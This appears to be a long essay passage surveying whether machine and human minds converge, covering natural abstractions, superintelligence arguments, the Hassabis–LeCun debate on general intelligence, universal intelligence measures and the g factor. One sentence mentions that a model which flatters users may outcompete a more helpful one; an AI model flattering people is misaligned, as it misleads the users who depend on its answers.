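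Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, question whether agreement between networks shows that they represent reality. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. Finding the same pattern of states in a second network wouldn't settle which. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between networks supports only the more modest conclusion that they develop similar useful structures. That is still enough to compare minds, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether the shared structure matches reality.

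### Information that survives at a distance

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth tries to explain convergence by looking at the world that minds have to predict. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use every day. Third, a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

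A one-litre flask of air at room temperature, for example, contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. The molecules collide so often that tiny uncertainties grow quickly, and these details soon become useless for prediction. If the flask is sealed and insulated, the energy, volume and number of molecules stay fixed, and together they determine the temperature, density and pressure. If someone heats the flask from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by a tenth, wherever the individual molecules are. To predict whether the flask would burst, an alien engineer would need the same few quantities as a human engineer.

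Wentworth generalises this in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each whisper can lose information about the original message but can't add any. The amount left can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off, and the only information left by then is what each whisper preserves almost perfectly. Wentworth treats the layers of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer, or the successive states of a gas, as steps in such a line.

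Information can also survive through copying. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old strings each time. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ², so individual strings become less reliable with each round. But the number of strings doubles each round, and the errors partly cancel in the average. The rounds add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average, never more than σ² in total, so the average remains at least as good a guide to the original length as a single copy would have been.

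One reader commented that the theorem's mathematics is close to a tautology, since it establishes little more than that information can't keep being lost forever. The reader also saw no general way to find the conserved quantities. Physicists already knew them for a gas, but nobody has derived the concept of a tree or a friendship this way.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more precise result about when two minds must share a concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. If Alice's variable can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, then Bob's variable must determine hers. This is because anything that can be worked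 out from each part alone belongs to the connection between them, which Bob's variable fully accounts for.

The extra condition on Alice's variable is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, because either one accounts for the connection. So Alice can be sure that his variable contains hers only if she could recover hers from either part. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about those of another portion far away.

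Many pairs of things have no such variable. Suppose two faulty sensors each show either 0 or 1 and agree nine times in ten. Neither reading determines the other, so the two have no exact information in common. Alice might treat the first reading as basic and Bob the second, and they would make equally good predictions with concepts that don't translate exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for small errors, but one sensor leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, nearly half the uncertainty of a coin toss. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same two things, which is a strong assumption for a person and a machine with different senses.

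How much information survives also depends on where the observer is. Someone who could follow and push individual molecules could use details that are useless to the engineer. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, note that larger systems may be able to track things in more detail than people can. Griffiths could accept the whole account of the gas and still expect a machine with more memory and finer instruments to use concepts that people don't have.

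### Resemblance through imitation

A network that learns from people may resemble them simply because its training data reflects their concepts. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that if a collection of pictures includes English captions, a network trained to predict everything in it has to learn the concepts that English speakers use. This applies more strongly to language models, because predicting the next word well requires tracking the distinctions that writers make.

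Some of those distinctions come from human limits. People call both yellow lights "yellow" because their eyes can't tell them apart. A language model has no cones, but it can learn from text to put the two lights in the same category. This is good evidence for mirroring but not for independent convergence, because the model didn't form the category from light itself. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to make AI systems that reason and perform like people. The systems could then come to resemble people even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

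Systems that learn without human examples provide a better test. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite the discovery of human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and so could not have copied them from human games. The case supports convergence in a small world with fixed rules, where the program and human players face exactly the same problem, but most human concepts are not constrained by anything like the rules of chess.

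Imitation and convergence also lead to different expectations about future training. If models resemble people mainly because they imitate text, the resemblance should weaken as companies rely more on rewards for correct answers and less on human examples. The resemblance should persist if it comes from the structure of the world.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

Evolution has produced capable animals more than once. The ancestors of crows and apes separated more than 300 million years ago, yet New Caledonian crows shape twigs into hooks to pull out insects, and chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites. Some jays hide food and move it later if another bird was watching. Birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals and use forebrain regions whose cells are arranged differently. These similar skills are evidence that animals can converge on the same abilities, but weaker evidence that they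 converge on the same methods, because a crow and a chimpanzee might solve the same puzzle in different ways.

Nerve cells also show a mixture of similarities and differences between species. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote an overview by Jan Kirchner, which reports that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have cells that respond to lines at a particular angle. These cells form a pinwheel pattern on the surface of the brain in some mammals but not in others.

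Octopuses are a harder case for the convergence view. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a simple worm-like animal. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can carry out many movements without detailed instructions from the central brain. Octopuses learn to open jars and find their way around, so their intelligence overlaps with that of vertebrates. But most species live only a year or two, mostly alone, and have nothing like the culture of apes. They show that evolution can produce flexible problem-solving without a vertebrate brain, though nobody knows how intelligent an animal with this kind of nervous system could become.

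Comparing animals can't settle the dispute with Griffiths, because both sides predict some convergence among them. All animals, including octopuses, crows and people, live under his three constraints. If they resemble one another, the cause could be those constraints or a world where certain ideas work well. People also tend to look for animal intelligence in familiar forms such as tool use, and may overlook other kinds. A better test needs a capable mind free of Griffiths's constraints.

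### What convergence predicts, and what it leaves open

The two views differ about what happens when a capable system gets far more data and computation. On Griffiths's account, it needs people's shortcuts less, so it should become less like people. Huh and colleagues expect it to become more like other large systems with broad training, and they think brains and machines face the same basic problem of extracting structure from what they sense. The convergence view also predicts that people could learn many of a machine's concepts quickly. Chan, Lang and Jenner compare this to a person who has never seen snow but needs only a few examples to grasp what it is. Griffiths's account gives no reason to expect this of concepts that a machine developed without human limits.

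Each view could be right about a different part of a mind. The human solver and the computer with the lookup table could represent a Rubik's cube the same way and still solve it differently.

Systems with similar representations can also differ in ability, because ability depends partly on how a system uses its representations. Two drivers may know the same map, but the one who can compare more routes will usually find a shorter one. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict the results of actions and found that the similarity of their internal states was partly independent of how well they could plan. Thomas argues that any two general intelligences could in principle recreate each other's explanations, but one might learn a subject far more easily or reliably than the other.

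Two networks can make different mistakes even when they agree almost perfectly overall. A thousand pictures form 499,500 pairs, and a network that misplaces one picture affects only the 999 pairs that include it. Two networks could therefore agree about 99.8% of the pairs while one of them mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement, an error that could kill someone on the road.

Minds that share an understanding of the world can still have different aims. A firefighter and an arsonist both need to know how fire spreads. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly argue, in discussing AI safety, that even if an AI system had a clear internal concept of what people value, its designers would still have to make it act on that concept. Minsky thought that an alien species far more advanced than humans might care about things that people could not understand, though it would probably still have to keep track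 of the space and time it used.

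## The view that machines will surpass people whatever their minds are like

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, made a prediction that does not depend on whether machines think as people do. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and people would soon be far behind. Good's definition covers only what the machine achieves, so it would fit a lookup table as well as a simulated brain.

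In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any person, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system that behaves superintelligently will change the world whether or not it is conscious. He also assumes that one measure can rank every system, which is disputed.

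Chalmers supports his first step by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This also bears on Griffiths's view. If some human strength does depend on human limits, a machine could still have it by running a simulated brain, limits included, and passing it the problems that need that strength. The simulation would take a lot of computation, 10¹⁸ operations a second by Lawrence's estimate, but if the brain is a machine, machines could in principle have any human ability.

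Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, though his argument gives no way to work out a date. In a remark reproduced on organism.earth, he also said that the machines of his day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Arbital's *Superintelligent* requires that, in each domain, the system either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform optimally. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where a careful child can hold any opponent to a draw.

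*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. At a million times human speed, eighty years of thinking would take 42 minutes. According to the notes, electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, although a brain makes up some of the difference by running billions of neurons at once. A fast mind would also have to wait for slower processes in the outside world, such as a two-year drug trial.

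A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, a million workers still need at least a tenth of the time that one would take. A reader of the notes doubted that adding workers helps much even when the work can be divided. By the reader's unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell 1,000- to 10,000-fold from 1800 to 2000. The reader blamed organisation, since scientists can't keep up with one another's results. Others replied that the easy discoveries are made first, and one who worked on graphene said each experiment was much harder than the last. Machines that share memories might avoid the organisational problem, but they would still face harder experiments.

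A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between people and other animals. He thinks each form of superintelligence is suited to different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others and so indirectly do what they can do. For example, a large enough group of ordinary minds might design a better one.

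### Buying back a weakness

A machine can often make up for a weakness by doing more of something else, as Deep Blue did against Kasparov by searching far more moves. It can also use tools, so a program that is poor at arithmetic can call a calculator.

Running several copies of a program can also reduce mistakes. Suppose a program gets one question in ten wrong. If three copies answer independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8%, because at least two copies have to get the same question wrong. But copies of the same program tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always do, the error rate stays at 10%.

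With enough data and computation, machines can do things that no person can. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, and then needed to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Within a year, DeepMind had used it to predict the structures of 200 million proteins.

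Some problems grow too fast for faster computers to help much. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. As in the earlier planning example, each added city multiplies the number of possible routes, so a much faster computer that checks every route can handle only a few more cities. Cleverer methods do much better, but LeCun argues more generally that most interesting search problems are intractable. This limits how far machines can surpass people, but they can still surpass them, because people can't check every route either.

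It is harder to make up for a weakness with more resources when nobody can define success. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. Choosing which scientific question is worth asking has no clear objective. He called it the hardest part of science and said that AI systems did not yet have that kind of creativity. The argument from resources is therefore much stronger for protein structures or chess than for judging whether a new field of research is worth starting.

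### Machines that do AI research

A new design might help where more resources don't. Thomas argues that training adjusts a language model's weights but never enlarges the set of functions that its architecture can express, so some errors remain until an engineer changes the architecture. An AI system that was good enough at AI research could make that change. It wouldn't need to surpass people at everything first. For instance, a system with a poor memory could design a successor with a better one.

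This works only if AI research doesn't itself require the missing ability. A system that can't judge which ideas are worth testing will struggle to build that judgment into its successor, unless it can try so many ideas that judgment hardly matters. Trying that many may be expensive, because testing ideas about AI takes computation.

How far the process goes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder. Chalmers imagines machines that each produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, so an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, and people might choose to stop it earlier. If the 10% gain held steady, fifty generations would multiply intelligence by about 117. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total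 gain would never exceed about 22%. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and it isn't clear what "10% more intelligent" would mean. Even with shrinking gains, though, a process that began at the level of the best human researchers would end somewhat above it.

### Competition for results

The people who pay for AI mostly care about what it does. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs will presumably want the more accurate one, whether or not it reasons like a doctor. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* predicts that competition between governments and between companies will lead their engineers to build ever smarter machines that outperform their opponents. If a method unlike any human one gives better results, a company that refuses to use it will tend to lose customers to one that uses it.

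But competition rewards only what buyers want and can check. As Karpathy's point about flattery suggests, a model that pleases its users may win out over one that helps them more. In some work, such as comforting someone after a death, customers may want a human manner or an actual human. And perhaps nobody will build a machine for a task that earns nothing. Competition is therefore a reason to expect machines to surpass people at most work that people pay for and can judge, which is a lot of work but not every intellectual activity.

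### Universal machines

A different argument starts from the theory of computation. An ordinary Turing machine has one fixed table of rules, so one machine might add numbers while another sorts them. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine that can simulate any of them. Its tape holds a description of another machine's rules, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out those rules one step at a time without changing its own. Laptops approximate a universal machine, since the same chip can run a spreadsheet or a chess program, but a true universal machine has unlimited tape.

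A person with a pencil can carry out the same steps as a computer, so with unlimited paper and time, they could compute anything a computer can. But at one step a second, they would need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps a second does in one second.

Hassabis used this idea in a public argument with LeCun in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, because people are highly specialised and only think they are general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports Hassabis's reply on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described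 the human brain and AI foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, as "approximate Turing Machines".

They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

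Hassabis's argument doesn't show that a brain able to run a program could also find it. A laptop can run a chess program, but someone has to write the program first. To learn anything computable, a brain would have to discover the right rules as well as follow them, and Turing's result doesn't guarantee that it can. The invention of chess and aeroplanes is better evidence that people can discover rules, because nobody gave them the rules in those cases.

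### LeCun's count

LeCun answered Hassabis with a counting argument. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task assigns a yes or no to each possible pattern. Two fibres have four patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. Three fibres have eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to that number.

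LeCun then allowed the brain 10¹⁴ connections and 32 bits to describe each one, which makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Such a brain can be set up in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, so it can perform at most that many of the tasks, a vanishingly small share. Even with only 52 fibres, which have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ patterns, there are more possible tasks than ways to set up the brain.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to machines too. A computer with 10²⁴ bits of memory, hundreds of millions of times as many as LeCun allows the brain, couldn't be set up for every task on 80 fibres. Nearly all of these tasks are also useless, because they assign yes and no without any pattern. LeCun told Manyika that by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. Hassabis thinks that natural systems have a structure that neural networks can learn. If so, the tasks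 that matter may be among the few that a brain or a computer can manage, and a count of all tasks doesn't show how many of the ones that matter are beyond either.

The two men are mostly answering different questions. Hassabis is talking about what a system could learn with unlimited time and memory, and he accepts that any finite system has to specialise, while LeCun is talking about finite systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* makes the same reply to Hassabis, arguing that even if brains are roughly universal in Turing's sense, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Whether machines will surpass people is a question about real limits, because with unlimited time and paper a person and a supercomputer could compute exactly the same things. Hassabis's own remarks illustrate the difference between the two questions. A month after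 calling foundation models approximate Turing machines, he said at Davos that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reports.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, but he told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He regards human ability as one specialised set of skills and sees no reason for machines to stop there. He and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

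The paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence, instead of AGI, as a goal for AI research. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't do. The measure is how quickly it learns new skills. LeCun and his colleagues see no need for such a system to copy people, because programs can surpass human performance by playing against themselves or exploring on a large scale in simulation.

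LeCun and his colleagues expect machine intelligence to specialise, partly because of a mathematical result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. In the earlier example of three fibres with eight patterns, a learner that has seen the right answer to seven patterns must guess the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 possible tasks fit what it has seen, one with a yes for the last pattern and one with a no. Averaged over all tasks, any method of guessing is therefore right half the time. To do better on some tasks, a learner needs an inductive bias, which will make its guesses worse on others. LeCun and his colleagues add that if resources are limited, a system that only folds proteins should do so better than one that also has to fold laundry.

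A specialist's advantage over a general system need not stop machines from surpassing people. The comparison assumes equal resources, and a general system with a hundred times as much computation might beat the specialist. Tasks may also share structure, so that practice at one helps with another, as the paper acknowledges. And, as with inductive biases, a machine could keep several specialised parts and choose among them.

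LeCun and his colleagues want the proposed measure to count only useful tasks, but they don't define usefulness. A system might learn a thousand office jobs in an afternoon and still be slow at physics. Whether it counted as superhuman would depend on the choice of tasks.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim for people than Hassabis does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. People guess at explanations, criticise the guesses and keep the ones that survive, and Deutsch sees no subject on which this method must fail. If a problem needs more memory or speed than a brain has, people can build tools to supply them. On this view, no machine or alien could have an idea that people could not in principle understand.

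If Deutsch's claim is right, no machine will ever understand something that people can't, in the way that a mouse can't understand prime numbers however long it lives. What Bostrom calls quality would then consist of speed, memory and perhaps better methods that people could also learn. Quality superintelligence could still exist in a weaker sense, because Bostrom only requires it to do things that people can't do in practice.

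Turing's result doesn't prove Deutsch's claim. A clerk could follow the rules of a program that does particle physics, one line at a time, without learning any physics. Carrying out a computation and understanding an explanation seem to be different abilities, and there is no theorem about explanations comparable to Turing's about computation. Thomas builds on Deutsch to make a similar claim about general intelligences, but he defines them by an unbounded ability to create explanations and assumes that people have it. The best evidence for that assumption is that people worked out quantum mechanics, which was no use to their ancestors. This shows that human understanding reaches far beyond what evolution required, but not that it has no limit.

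Even if Deutsch is entirely right, machines could leave people far behind. If a machine wrote an explanation ten million pages long, each page clear to a patient reader, a person reading 300 pages a day would need 91 years to finish it.

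## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence

When Chalmers ranks future AI against people and mice, he assumes that all three can be placed on one scale. Anyone who uses the labels "below human", "human-level" and "above human" makes the same assumption. Some researchers have tried to define such a scale mathematically, while others argue that no neutral one can exist.

### A universal measure

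Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into a formula. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses how many land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The rewards define the goal, so a game, an exam or a job can all count as environments.

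An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with the sum taken over every environment μ in a set E. Here π is the agent, which is a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

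The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. One with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter want agents that expect simple rules to score higher on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

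On this measure, Deep Blue scores very low, because it only plays chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and follows the table nine times in ten, would score higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can settle this by calculating the scores directly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The measure can only be approximated, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that building a usable test from it is not straightforward.

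### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Sorting a list takes one line in a programming language with a built-in sorting command and many lines in one without. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that somebody has to choose. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program. But even a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

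Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can affect scores. They used a version of the measure in which scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an environment begins with two buttons, and pressing the left one brings full reward forever while pressing the right one brings none. On some reference machines, this environment has 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that presses left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that presses right scores below 0.001, however well they do in other environments. On another machine, an environment with the buttons swapped has the same weight, and the ranking reverses.

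Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, can score close to the minimum on another. An AIXI designed for a bad machine might start out convinced that any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. If the routine predicts one bit in three correctly, AIXI will keep to it, although tossing a coin would get half right. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

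Nobody has found a neutral way to rule out these contrived reference machines as unnatural. One attempt rated machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of ratings exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. Deep Blue probably ranks below the crude learner on any simple reference machine. The ranking of a person against a language model is less certain, because each does better than the other in many environments and the result could depend on how much weight those environments get.

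### No privileged weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be good with some and bad with others.
3. There is no uniquely correct way to divide goals and environments into kinds, or to weight the kinds against one another.
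4. Unless the abilities are closely correlated, different divisions and weights produce different rankings.
5. So any single number for a system's intelligence is partly arbitrary.

How a test divides intelligence into abilities matters as much as how it weights them. If a test scores vision as one ability, vision counts once, but if it scores recognising faces, judging distances and reading maps separately, vision counts three times. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition. Using human abilities as the standard avoids some of these choices, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, shouldn't be the standard instead.

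An invented example shows what the weights do. Two systems take tests of four abilities, each marked out of 100.

| Ability | System A | System B | First weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Recalling facts | 90 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Understanding a street scene | 40 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Handling objects | 35 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the first weights, A scores 76.5 and B scores 53. Reversing the weights puts B ahead, 72 to 53.5. An accountant might prefer the first set and a removal firm the second, each with good reason, but neither set measures intelligence in general.

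Suppose a third system, C, scores 95, 90, 90 and 85. It is at least as good as A and B on every ability and better than each on at least one, so it ranks above both with any set of positive weights. Mathematicians say that C dominates A and B. The size of its lead still depends on the weights. C beats A by 15 points with the first set and by 35 with the reversed set, so it would be meaningless to call C 20% more intelligent than A. The same problem affects Chalmers's imagined machines, each 10% more intelligent than the last.

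Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another when the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could simulate. Any two agents that behave differently will choose different actions at some point. One possible environment gives the first agent full reward from then on and the second nothing, while another does the opposite. But most of these environments interest nobody. On a list limited to tasks that people care about, one system can easily dominate another.

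Good's and Bostrom's definitions require superiority in all or virtually all intellectual domains, which doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a good objection to a neutral measure of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out a machine that exceeds people at everything people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is less likely than one with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and they expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. This is a separate prediction, which the number of dimensions of intelligence doesn't support. A different architecture doesn't guarantee a weakness either, as the Rubik's cube lookup table shows.

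### Savant systems and strange mistakes

Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some respects and falls well short in others. These systems don't fit the usual picture, in which AI progresses from narrow programs to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Her examples include the chatbots ChatGPT and Llama 2, which are much more general than a chess program but had trouble with tasks such as counting. She warns that people who expect AI to behave just like a human before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

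A savant system could match a person's total score without resembling a person. With equal weights, A scores 65 and B scores 62.5, so they are almost level although they are good at different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbers who must all pass the three-quarter mark on a mountain but can take different paths, but they reject the comparison because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

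They also have reservations about the word "savant" because it comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a disability has one extraordinary skill, and many autistic people object to being stereotyped this way. Their own term, "strange intelligence", implies only that the human pattern is familiar, not that it is normal. They consider AI stranger than an octopus, because an octopus, like a person, has to find food, find a mate and move around in the natural world.

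A machine's differences from humans affect how its mistakes should be interpreted. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, or change its answer when a picture is altered in ways no person can see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs responded consistently to real features of the pictures that people don't notice. They also point out that people have blind spots, and that nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses a system because of one absurd error, but it's less convincing if the errors are common or affect something important, such as recognising a pedestrian.

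### Whether people are general intelligences

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that human ability should not mark the point at which intelligence becomes general. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Computer programs can estimate what someone's face looks like from their voice, recover a password from the sound of typing, and judge from a picture of the retina whether a person smokes. Yampolskiy says that people can't do these things without computers and are unlikely to learn, so they are not general intelligences.

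Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the million fibres in a random order, which then stays fixed. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene no longer arrive side by side. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. On this view, the human visual system is specialised for inputs arranged in a particular way. Nobody has tried this, but people's difficulties with other unfamiliar tasks are well documented. Most people are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points. According to the AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, people asked for the longest route do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited point.

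People overlook such limits partly because of how they test intelligence. Chollet notes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since a question nobody could answer would be useless for comparing one person with another. Such tests make human intelligence look more general than it is.

No existing machine meets Yampolskiy's very demanding definition. The program that examines retinas can't recover passwords, for example. He replies that a machine could contain all these programs and choose among them, whereas people can't combine their skills in one head. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, but this follows from his definition, because a system that can learn whatever any agent can learn must match people at everything from the start. He also suggests that, averaged over all possible problems, AI was already smarter than any individual person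 in 2020. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, that average depends on how one counts the problems. His examples do show that the human level is one pattern of abilities and not a natural boundary between narrow and general intelligence.

### The general factor in people

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest if abilities are only weakly correlated. If systems that are good at one thing are nearly always good at the others, most choices of weights give almost the same ranking.

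People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to account for it. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

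To find a general factor, researchers weight the test scores so that their total captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In the simplest version, called principal component analysis, they first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted total captures 75% of their combined variance. It would capture 50% even if the tests were uncorrelated, because each supplies half the variance. A high percentage is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor when there are few tests. In large sets of tests given to people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac.

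A correlation near 0.5 counts against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim, which follows the psychologist Howard Gardner, that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. Still, a general factor of this size leaves at least half of the variance unexplained, and the usual tests leave out abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel count as intelligent, such as grasping objects and responding to emotional cues.

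A general factor also doesn't reveal what causes the correlations it summarizes. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this statistical factor from a single mental capacity behind all the scores, such as processing speed. Scores would correlate even without such a capacity if each test used many small mental processes and the tests shared some of them.

### A common factor among language models

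Language models have a general factor too, and it is stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac took test results for 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests included arithmetic problems, general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

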